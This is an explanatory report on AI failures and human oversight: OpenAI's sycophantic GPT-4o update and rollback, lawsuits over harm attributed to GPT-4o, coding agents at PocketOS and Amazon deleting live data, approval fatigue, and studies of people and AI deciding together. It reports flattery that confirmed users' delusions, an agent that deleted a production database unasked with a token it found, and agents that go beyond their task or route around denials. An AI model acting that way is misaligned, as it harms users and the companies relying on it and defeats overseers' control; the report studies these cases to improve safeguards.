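In its safety evaluations, OpenAI mostly tested for harm that a malicious user could cause, such as by asking for help with an attack. It also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. It had some tests for hallucination (making things up) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. These tests largely did not cover ordinary users who receive too much encouragement.

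Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users seemed to like the new model. However, the test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better ratings, so the model would probably have done well whether or not its advice was good.

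Average ratings can also hide serious failures that affect few people. Suppose that users approve of 70% of the old model's answers. The new model raises this to 72% in 99 of every 100 conversations, but in the remaining one the user is in distress and dislikes every answer. Overall approval still rises, to about 71%. It could rise even further, because a distressed person may welcome an answer that agrees with him.

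OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because some testers felt vaguely uneasy about it. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison thinks the company's biggest mistake in the episode was trusting its metrics over its testers.

OpenAI could easily have investigated the testers' doubts, even though the testers had not named the fault that later mattered. It could have asked them for the conversations that bothered them and spent another week finding out what those had in common. The decision is easier to criticize in hindsight, and a company that stopped for every vague doubt would release very little, but a delay here would have done little harm because OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle.

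### What the rollback could restore

The rollback gave users the earlier model and its more balanced answers, though they presumably also lost whatever the update had improved. As with the bank customer's late fee, the rollback could not undo what users had already done on ChatGPT's advice, such as sending a relative a furious message. OpenAI did not say in either post that it had tried to warn people who had used the model that weekend. Working out who had acted on bad advice would have been hard, but OpenAI could have put a notice in ChatGPT telling everyone to treat those answers with caution.

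Some effects could also have remained in the service. If ChatGPT's memory had stored something from a flattering conversation, the restored model could have used it later. The ratings from those four days might also make a future model more flattering, unless OpenAI left them out of its training data.

OpenAI could bring back the earlier model because it had kept a copy. A model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Konduru (2026) argues in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* that nobody can reliably recover an earlier model from its changed weights without a saved copy or retraining. The same weights support many behaviors, so training a sycophantic model to flatter less would also change other behaviors, producing a third model that might have new faults.

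Developers can avoid this problem by leaving the main weights alone and putting the new behavior in a separate part that they can remove. The system prompt works in a similar way, which helps explain why OpenAI could change it on Sunday night, before it started the rollback. Konduru proposes a recoverability factor to measure how well a developer has restored a model:

RF = 1 − D(original, restored) ÷ D(original, updated)

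D measures how much two models differ in the probabilities they assign to possible answers. If the restored model behaves exactly like the original, the first D is zero and RF is 1. If it differs from the original as much as the updated model did, RF is 0. OpenAI's rollback may well have achieved an RF of 1, but the formula doesn't measure the update's effects on users.

Besides a saved copy, a developer needs control of every copy in use. ChatGPT runs on servers that OpenAI controls, so the company could replace the model for everyone. Some developers instead publish their models' weights for anyone to download. They can take down the file, publish a corrected one and ask people to switch, but they cannot delete the copies on other people's computers or make anyone install the new version. Some users may never hear about the problem, and others may prefer the faulty model.

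But OpenAI's control also meant that users received the April update without asking for it. A business that runs its own copy of an open model can keep the version it has tested, and outside researchers can examine that version years later. The best arrangement depends on whether harm is more likely to come from bad versions that developers can't withdraw or from bad updates that users can't refuse.

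### Who answered for the update

OpenAI found the problem soon after releasing the update and published an unusually frank explanation. Willison called the first post "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after a service breaks down.

Still, OpenAI decided what to disclose. In its posts it wrote "we" throughout and did not identify the person or team who approved the launch. Outsiders could see the flattering answers, and Willison had written about the change to the system prompt before the second post appeared, but outsiders had no access to the weights of the reward signals, the test scores, the testers' notes or the number of people in the A/B test. The public could complain or stop using ChatGPT but could not demand any of these records.

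OpenAI also did not announce the update in advance, and later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. Users who noticed over the weekend that ChatGPT had become oddly enthusiastic had no easy way to learn that the model had changed.

In the second post, OpenAI promised to treat faults in a model's behavior, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence came from testers' impressions and A/B tests looked good. Under that rule, the April update should probably not have gone out. OpenAI also said it would give spot checks more weight, improve its tests, let volunteers try some updates early, and explain the known limitations of each update.

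Anyone can check the last promise by reading the release notes. The promise to block launches is much harder to check, because OpenAI set no pass mark and did not say who would decide. Outsiders will not usually hear about an update that the company held back. OpenAI also wrote that it would keep relying on real-world use to find subtle problems. This is realistic, but it means that users will sometimes encounter them first.

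OpenAI wrote on May 2 that it was already adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It removed GPT-4o from the consumer app on February 13, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) reports that the company has also said its newer models are better at recognizing when a user needs urgent attention. None of this shows whether OpenAI has kept its promise to block launches. Several state attorneys general accuse it of still rushing from one release to the next without enough testing, but they have not yet proved this in court.

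### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

Many people have sued OpenAI over harm they attribute to GPT-4o. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated February 3, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to coordinate twelve cases from several California counties under one judge, and paused them until that judge was in place. OpenAI supported the request, while the plaintiffs in two of the cases opposed it. In August a new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Neither decision settled whether GPT-4o was defective or harmed anyone.

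The plaintiffs' lawyers allege that ChatGPT's design made users psychologically dependent through its humanlike manner, stored memories and heightened sycophancy, and that OpenAI released the chatbot without reasonable testing or warnings. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, notes that five of the eight cases in the original request involve deaths, including those of boys aged 16 and 17. It also cautions that the request is a partisan document.

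A later complaint alleges behavior that closely resembles what OpenAI described in the April update. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that when Lines told GPT-4o he was worried about being in "a crazy delusion", the model replied that doubt was "part of the journey" and confirmed his belief that he was Jesus Christ.

In their *First Amended Complaint*, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine bring several claims, including strict product liability and negligence. For strict product liability, they would have to prove that ChatGPT had a defective design or lacked adequate warnings, and that this caused their son's death. The negligence claim would require proof that OpenAI was careless.

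OpenAI denies responsibility. In the Raine case, it blamed the boy's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*). It cited its terms of use, which bar minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and bar anyone from using it for self-harm (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*). It also invoked Section 230, a federal law that generally protects online services from liability for content supplied by others. It is not obvious that this protection should cover text that OpenAI's own model generates.

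In separate suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If courts accept this argument, strict product liability will not apply, and plaintiffs will have to rely on claims such as negligence. OpenAI's own posts could then become important, because the company wrote about the risk of emotional reliance on ChatGPT in a post on May 2, 2025, and would find it difficult to call that risk unforeseeable after that date.

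The number of cases is still growing. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. A federal judge has also allowed the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025, to sue OpenAI while his mother's estate pursues a separate case in state court. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the ruling concerned only whether both cases could go ahead.

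These suits are about GPT-4o in general, and some concern events long after the rollback. Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026, more than nine months after OpenAI withdrew the April update. Her parents allege that GPT-4o gave her a 25-day schedule for stopping her medication and encouraged her to hide this from her doctors. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model it has since discontinued. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI had not yet answered the claims in court. If the parents are right, restoring an earlier version in April 2025 did not make GPT-4o safe.

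It may be difficult for plaintiffs to prove that the model caused a particular harm. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, so someone who used ChatGPT throughout that time had talked to several versions. Saved conversations show what the model wrote, but an expert would need to run both versions to test whether a different one would have answered more safely. Since OpenAI has removed GPT-4o from its consumer app, a plaintiff would probably need a court order to get access to those versions, assuming the company has kept them all.

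## AI agents that deleted live company data

A rollback like OpenAI's cannot bring back data that an agent has deleted. In the two incidents below, an agent deleted something a company was using.

This section covers two reported incidents, one at PocketOS, a small software company, in April 2026, and the other at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, in December 2025. Much of the PocketOS story comes from the company's founder, and the Amazon story rests largely on four unnamed people whose account Amazon disputes.

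### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It stored its data with Railway, a company that rents out servers and storage. The founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion on X on Saturday, April 25, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that it happened "yesterday afternoon", which means Friday, April 24, although several reports give the 25th.

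According to Crane, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage disk in the cloud, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found the token it needed, a password for programs, in an unrelated file. It then sent a single delete command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions. The volume held the production database, the live database that customers relied on, and the backups were lost with it.

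Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he had no idea it could delete a database. Railway agrees that the token could do this. Its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. The agent was working on the test system, but the token also gave it access to the live one.

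Railway's API carried out the command immediately, without requiring confirmation. If someone had deleted the same volume through Railway's website, the company would have waited 48 hours before erasing the data. Crane doesn't say whether Cursor required a person to approve the command or whether he had set it to run commands without approval. The answer would affect how much of the blame is his.

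Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. Even a programmer watching the screen would have struggled to read the command, work out which volume it referred to and stop it. Crane says he alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS restored it, and he spent Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while drivers arrived to collect their cars. On Sunday, Railway recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that both Crane and Cooper say this took about 30 minutes once they were in contact. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and Abdelwahab says the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look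 unavailable. The data had therefore been recoverable all along, but Crane did not know this for about two days. PocketOS presumably then had to merge the recovered data with any bookings made since Friday.

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data. The agent wrote that it had guessed the command would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken its rules. Crane called this a confession, but a language model asked to explain a mistake will write a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the command. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises treating such details with skepticism. The rule the agent quoted also concerns destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command.

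Railway has confirmed the command, the extent of the token's access and the lack of a delay. The credential problem, the token's original purpose and the nine-second figure come from Crane's account, and the reason for the deletion comes from the agent's own explanation. A full log of what the agent read and did would be much better evidence.

### The Kiro disruption at Amazon

The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported in February 2026 that a system AWS customers use had gone down for 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to the system. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", the setup in which the system ran.

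The system was AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending. In its public reply, Amazon said the disruption affected that one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon calls the interruption "brief" but doesn't say how long it lasted. The 13-hour figure and the description of what Kiro did both come from the newspaper's sources.

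Those sources said that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them. AWS normally required a second person to approve such changes, but did not in this case. Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". These accounts fit together fairly well, because the engineer's role allowed too much and Kiro acted with that role. It is still unclear whether the engineer approved a request from Kiro or someone had turned the requests off. One senior employee said that the engineers let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests that nobody checked the individual steps.

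Neither side has said how long anyone had to intervene. AWS took 13 hours to restore Cost Explorer, but the chance to stop Kiro may have lasted only seconds. Neither account mentions whether any data was lost.

The Financial Times also reported an earlier outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". But a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon, so the company seems to be disputing mainly where it happened.

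### Who blamed whom

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. He wrote that Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands but that its agent ignored written rules. He thought Railway's failures were arguably worse, because its API deleted data without confirmation, its backups sat in the same volume as the data, and any token could be used for any operation.

Many readers blamed Crane. Boran (2026), in *Vibe coding killed PocketOS's database, not the AI*, quotes a viral reply, "100% this guy's fault", which she finds harsh but "not entirely wrong". She mainly argues that Crane gave an agent unsupervised access to live systems with a powerful token within reach. She is right about the token, and PocketOS should also have had a recent backup outside Railway. But she assumes that Crane was vibe coding (accepting an AI's work without reviewing it), and he does not say so in his post.

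Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a full-permission token and an old part of the API. Abdelwahab was more willing to accept fault. He wrote that Railway already offered narrower tokens but had not made it obvious which one to choose. This contradicts Crane's claim that Railway had no such tokens. A token for staging alone should have kept the agent out of production. But none of the three kinds of token Abdelwahab lists is limited to one type of task, such as changing domains, so Crane's complaint is partly justified.

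The best evidence against Railway comes from another customer. On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, reported losing a production database after running the same API command on the wrong volume. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window covered only the website. Railway therefore knew about the gap, and knew that customers could lose data this way without a rogue agent. The reply did not mention disaster backups. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views and the chief executive's help, which an ordinary customer cannot count on.

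Tom's Hardware had found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), after Railway recovered the data. The rental companies would normally turn to PocketOS for an explanation or compensation. Product liability law may not help them much, since the new European rules exclude data used for professional purposes.

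Amazon says the December disruption was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that any developer tool could have caused it. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same mistake, but points out that an AI agent made this one. Narrower permissions would have prevented the disruption, as Amazon says, but the agent's permissions explain only why it could delete the environment. An experienced engineer with the same access would probably have looked for a smaller repair before deleting a live environment.

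Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, and some of the employees who spoke to the Financial Times doubted that AI tools were useful for most of their work. By calling the cause "user error", Amazon also blames a person, but it does not identify in its statement who misconfigured the role. If someone else set the permissions, the engineer who used Kiro could become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

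### Making deletions reversible

Railway changed its API within days. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated May 1, announced that the API would also wait 48 hours before erasing a volume. According to an earlier post by Abdelwahab, Railway's software schedules the deletion and leaves the data in place until then. Customers who delete a volume on the website also get an email with a link to restore it. Railway now delays the deletion of backups too.

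Crane says the deletion took about nine seconds. He noticed within ten minutes, so a 48-hour window would have given him ample time to undo it. According to an August 2026 reply to a customer in the support thread *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), nobody can shorten the window. This is inconvenient for people who want their data gone, but it also prevents an agent from skipping the wait.

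The window has to be longer than the time it takes to notice the loss. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the 48 hours run out at 5 p.m. on Sunday, and a company that closes for the weekend won't find out until Monday. Delayed deletion also doesn't help when a command empties a database, because the volume still exists and Railway has no volume deletion to delay. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had lost data this way asked for the same help as PocketOS. The reply called these "two very different scenarios", because the PocketOS agent had deleted a whole volume.

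Backups protect against both kinds of loss if they are recent and separate. With a recent backup, a company can lose only what it has added since the last copy. PocketOS had three months of bookings at risk, which a nightly copy would have limited to a day's at most. A separate backup is stored elsewhere and can't be deleted with the same token, so an agent that deletes the original can't also delete the copy. Claude Code erased engineer Alexey Grigorev's live website and its database after a setup mistake on a new laptop. Like Crane, he depended on his provider, and *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that AWS support helped him recover the data.

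Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't keep it to its task. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than asked while staying within their permissions. The study also notes that agents are designed to try other routes after a request is denied. With a staging token, the PocketOS agent could still have wrecked the staging environment, but that would have been a much smaller problem.

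Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to production systems, along with staff training. In March 2026, after separate outages in Amazon's retail business, Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reported a further approval rule. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It said only one of the retail incidents involved an AI tool, and that in this case an engineer had followed bad advice the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki.

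Railway's website has a staged changes feature that lists proposed changes, shows how each would alter the project, and applies none of them until the user deploys them. PocketOS had access to this feature in April, but it did not stop the agent, which sent its command directly to the API. Crane concluded that companies should enforce safety rules in the API and the token system, because instructions in a prompt are only advisory.

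A company can also let an agent make reversible changes freely and require approval for the rest. Someone then has to sort the actions correctly, which Waghmare and Sufi found difficult with agent tools. Sorting them by name is not enough, since in April deleting a Railway volume was reversible through the website but irreversible through the API. Delayed deletion makes the sorting easier because it makes a dangerous action reversible, so the action no longer needs approval.

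### How often to ask for approval

Many agents show people the result only when the task is finished. For *When Should Users Check?*, a paper for the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people use agents for jobs such as planning a trip or processing invoices. Seven disliked checking only at the end, but they didn't want to check everything either. One said they would "rather do it myself" than review every step.

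When the participants found an error, they usually traced it back through the agent's steps, corrected it and had the agent redo the work that followed. Zhou and colleagues modeled this process to place checks where they should minimize the total time. They then had 48 people try both the model's schedule and a single check at the end. People finished 13.54% faster on average with the intermediate checks, and 39 of the 48 preferred them.

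A simpler calculation with invented numbers shows why a middle course can win. An agent takes 30 steps of 30 seconds each and has a 2% chance of an error at each step. A check takes 20 seconds and always catches an error, after which the agent repeats everything since the last check. If the user checks after every k steps, the expected time in seconds is

T = (30 ÷ k) × (30k + 20) ÷ 0.98^k

The first part is the number of checks the task needs if all goes well. The second is the time for one stretch of work and its check. The chance that a stretch contains no error is 0.98^k, and dividing by it allows for repeats. The task takes about 28 minutes with a single check at the end, about 26 with a check after every step, and about 19 with a check every five steps.

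A schedule like this works only if the agent can redo its work. At PocketOS, a check one step after the deletion would have been too late. An irreversible action needs a check beforehand, even if the user has just looked at the agent's progress.

People also have to read what they approve. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than the others. Knowing the risks evidently isn't enough, although heavy use may explain the difference, since heavy users may hear about more incidents and face more prompts. The developers were recruited through social media, referrals and an online panel, so the 61% may not hold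 for all developers.

Fatigue probably explains some of this. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. The paper warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, particularly in tools that use past decisions to set future permissions. Such a tool could stop asking for approval because a tired user kept granting it.

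*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, and some reports had both problems. An approval prompt usually shows the command but not what it will do to the files, and a short command can start a long script that the user never sees. The study covers only cases that went wrong, so it can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

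Companies can reduce the number of prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated space where it can act freely but can't reach anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic as saying that this reduced prompts in Claude Code by 84%. At that rate, a session with 200 prompts would have 32, few enough that a person might read them. A sandbox could also have stopped the PocketOS deletion if it had kept the agent away from either the token or Railway's API. The same review notes that a sandbox works only if someone has configured it correctly. Incorrect configuration was also the problem with Amazon's access controls.

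The remaining prompts should explain what an action will do and whether anyone can undo it. For the PocketOS volume, the user would have seen that the command would immediately erase the live database and its backups. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. But an agent can type a name, and one with access to the user's inbox could approve its own request. The request for approval therefore has to reach the person through a channel the agent can't use.

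## Experiments comparing people, AI and the two together

Even when a request for approval reaches the right person, that person can approve a wrong action or reject a correct one, so human oversight can make results worse. In many experiments, people and AI systems have done the same task separately and together, and on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. This average is not enough reason for a company to remove its human reviewers, because the result depends on what the combination is compared with, the task and how the researchers counted errors.

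### What the combination is compared with

Researchers can compare people and AI working together with people alone, with AI alone, or with whichever of the two does better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews that shows why the choice of comparison matters. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, and people who saw the AI's prediction before deciding were right 69% of the time. The combination was 14 percentage points more accurate than people alone, but 4 points less accurate than the AI alone.

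The same researchers tried the design on photographs of birds, with an AI as accurate as the earlier one. People alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%, so here each made up for some of the other's mistakes.

The right comparison depends on the choice somebody has to make. If a hospital must leave diagnosis to a doctor, for legal or ethical reasons, it needs to know whether doctors do better with the software than without it. The bank in the invented example could let its fraud filter refuse payments without a clerk, so it should compare the filter alone with the filter and clerk working together. A more demanding test compares the combination with whichever of the two does better alone, to find out whether they achieve more together than either could separately. Vaccaro and her coauthors call this synergy.

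### The 2024 meta-analysis

A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled results from 74 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people, AI and the two together on the same task. The papers covered 106 experiments and gave 370 effect sizes, since many experiments tested several versions of a system or used several measures of success.

One experiment may count correct diagnoses while another measures the error in a price forecast. To compare them, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g:

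g = J × (average of the combination − average of the baseline) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary within the groups. J is slightly below 1 and corrects for a tendency to overstate differences in small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the combination scored about 2.3 points below the baseline. Researchers usually call a g of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

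The combination had a g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) compared with the better of people or AI alone, and 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) compared with people alone. AI usually improved people's performance, but often not enough to match the AI alone. The gain over people alone may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers found signs that journals favor studies reporting such gains. The comparison with the better of the two probably slightly understates how well the combination did, because when people and AI are about equally good, the higher score is partly due to luck.

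The results also varied enormously, and hardly any of the variation was due to sampling error, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace.

The results depended partly on the type of task. When people chose between fixed options, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When they created something open-ended, such as text, it did better (g = 0.19), but this gain is uncertain because only 34 effect sizes came from creation tasks and the interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48. The difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Oversight mostly involves choosing between fixed options, as when a clerk releases or refuses a payment.

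Which party was stronger mattered more. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI alone outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). The second result is the most relevant to oversight, because the AI was the better party but people nearly always made the final decision. Giving people that decision moderately lowered performance in those experiments.

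Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The hotel and bird experiments fit this explanation, but the meta-analysis did not test it directly. The meta-analysis also provides little evidence about dividing the work, since only three of its experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance.

Newer studies in the sample had less discouraging results. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023.

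### What people learn from feedback

The participants in these experiments had little chance to find out when the AI was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, recorded how each experiment in the same 74 papers was set up. Participants typically attended one session, had no practice and worked through a median of 30 cases. Only 10 of the 74 studies included a condition in which people learned the correct answer after each case.

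Studies without this feedback had an estimated g of −0.17 against the better party, and studies with it had 0.12, but both estimates are compatible with zero. The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its outputs. With explanations but no feedback, g was −0.31, and the interval was well below zero. With both explanations and feedback, g was 0.30, though the interval was −0.18 to 0.48.

This may help explain why the original meta-analysis found no significant benefit from explanations, since someone who never learns the correct answer can't tell a sound explanation from a persuasive mistake. But none of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Only 10 studies gave feedback, so Berger and colleagues' finding is a promising hypothesis but not yet a reliable estimate.

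Feedback is also harder to provide outside a laboratory because the correct answer often arrives late or never. With an adaptive system, what people learn about one version may be wrong for the next. If the clerk spends a month learning that the filter misjudges students' payments, and Sunday's update fixes that fault, his experience will lead him to override correct decisions.

### Experiments with newer models

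The 2024 meta-analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI that classify or predict. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) had AI agents find and analyze experiments with generative AI, such as chatbots. By October 26, 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People and AI together again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35).

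Only 171 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, support the second figure, because most researchers did not test the AI alone. When the team left out eight unusual experiments, the figure shrank to −0.20. The agents may also have made mistakes in selecting papers or copying numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a model from a different company check others. They call this a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability. Still, the combination did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, as the researchers had suspected in 2024. This too is a correlation, and the tasks that people divided up may have suited a combination anyway.

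Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a division of labor directly. They asked Americans recruited online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct answer and had a chance of a further prize. The AI, GPT-4o without web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. In July 2024, the researchers first measured how people responded to different probabilities. They used the results to design several arrangements, which they compared in September using new participants.

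| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People decide without seeing the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People see the estimate and make every decision | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

People who saw the AI's estimate did better than people who didn't and slightly worse than the AI alone, much as in the meta-analyses. The best arrangements left the cases where the AI was confident to the AI. When it estimated a probability below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better to follow it. When its estimate was 50%, people were right about 62% of the time. Once the cases were divided this way, showing people the estimate made almost no difference.

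The participants overrode the AI too often mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. Participants saw the right answer after every statement, but this feedback alone did not produce synergy. The AI gave no explanations, however, and Berger's team thought combining explanations with feedback looked most promising.

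Professionals may make a different mistake. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study by Moehring and others of hundreds of radiologists. On average, they did about as well with an AI tool as without it, although the tool alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of them. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also overlooked that it often used the same information they did, so they counted some evidence twice. Training people to doubt themselves might help the fact-checkers but would do less for the radiologists.

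To see what a better model would change, Agarwal and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, on 5,000 of the statements with web access. It was right on 86.4% of them. They predict that people who saw its estimates and made every decision would be right on 83.0%, and that the best division of cases between people and the model would reach 86.7%, with people deciding 13.9% of them. They did not run a new trial with people, but assumed that people would respond to each probability as they did in 2024. People who know that a model is better may defer to it more.

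The prediction may overstate how much people contribute. The researchers checked 20 of the model's apparent errors and judged that the database's own answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. If that is typical, the model makes fewer real mistakes than its score indicates, and people have fewer to correct.

### When an override helps

A simple formula shows why reviewers can help with a weak system and harm a strong one. Let a be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. The final accuracy is

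a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

The first part is the correct outputs that survive the review, and the second is the errors that the reviewer fixes. Review improves accuracy only if the errors fixed outnumber the correct outputs spoiled:

(1 − a)c > af, or a < c ÷ (c + f)

Suppose the bank's clerk corrects 40% of the filter's errors and wrongly overrides 3% of its correct decisions. If the filter is right 80% of the time, it makes 200 errors in 1,000 payments. The clerk corrects 80 of them and wrongly overrides 24 of the 800 correct decisions, so accuracy rises to 85.6%. If the filter is right 95% of the time, the clerk corrects 20 of its 50 errors but wrongly overrides about 28 of the 950 correct decisions, so accuracy falls to 94.15%.

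The clerk is equally skilled in both cases. With these values of c and f, he stops improving accuracy once the filter is right about 93% of the time. To improve on a filter that is right 99% of the time, he would have to wrongly override fewer than about four in 1,000 of its correct decisions.

An update can therefore turn a helpful reviewer into a harmful one even if his instructions stay the same, and drift can later make him helpful again. In practice c and f will probably change too, because an update may remove the obvious errors and leave the ones people find hardest to spot. The bank would need to measure all three numbers again after each major update, using a sample of payments for which it knows the correct answers.

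In the hotel test, accuracy fell from 73% for the AI alone to 69% for people and the AI together. By the formula, people must have wrongly overridden at least 5% of the AI's correct answers, and more if they also corrected any of its errors. In the bird test, accuracy rose from 73% to 90%, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors.

If a reviewer accepts every answer, c and f are both zero and the final accuracy is a, the same as the AI's own. This wastes the reviewer's time but doesn't make decisions less accurate. Where the combination was less accurate than the AI, people must have rejected too many correct answers.

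### When a few errors cost much more than the rest

Accuracy counts every error equally. Vaccaro and colleagues note that in areas such as radiology and bail, rare errors can be extremely harmful, and a person who prevents them may be worth having even if the AI is more accurate on average.

The filter that is right 95% of the time makes 50 errors per 1,000 payments. If 48 of them cost $10 each and the other two cost $5,000 each, the errors cost $10,480 without the clerk. The clerk corrects 40% of each kind on average but adds about 28 errors through wrong overrides. If those also cost $10 each, the total falls to about $6,570, although accuracy drops from 95% to 94.15%.

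If he catches only the cheap errors, the total is about $10,570, and the bank would have been slightly better off without him, even before counting his salary. His own mistakes can also wipe out the whole saving, for example if he releases one payment in every 1,000 that the filter had rightly held and a thief gets $5,000.

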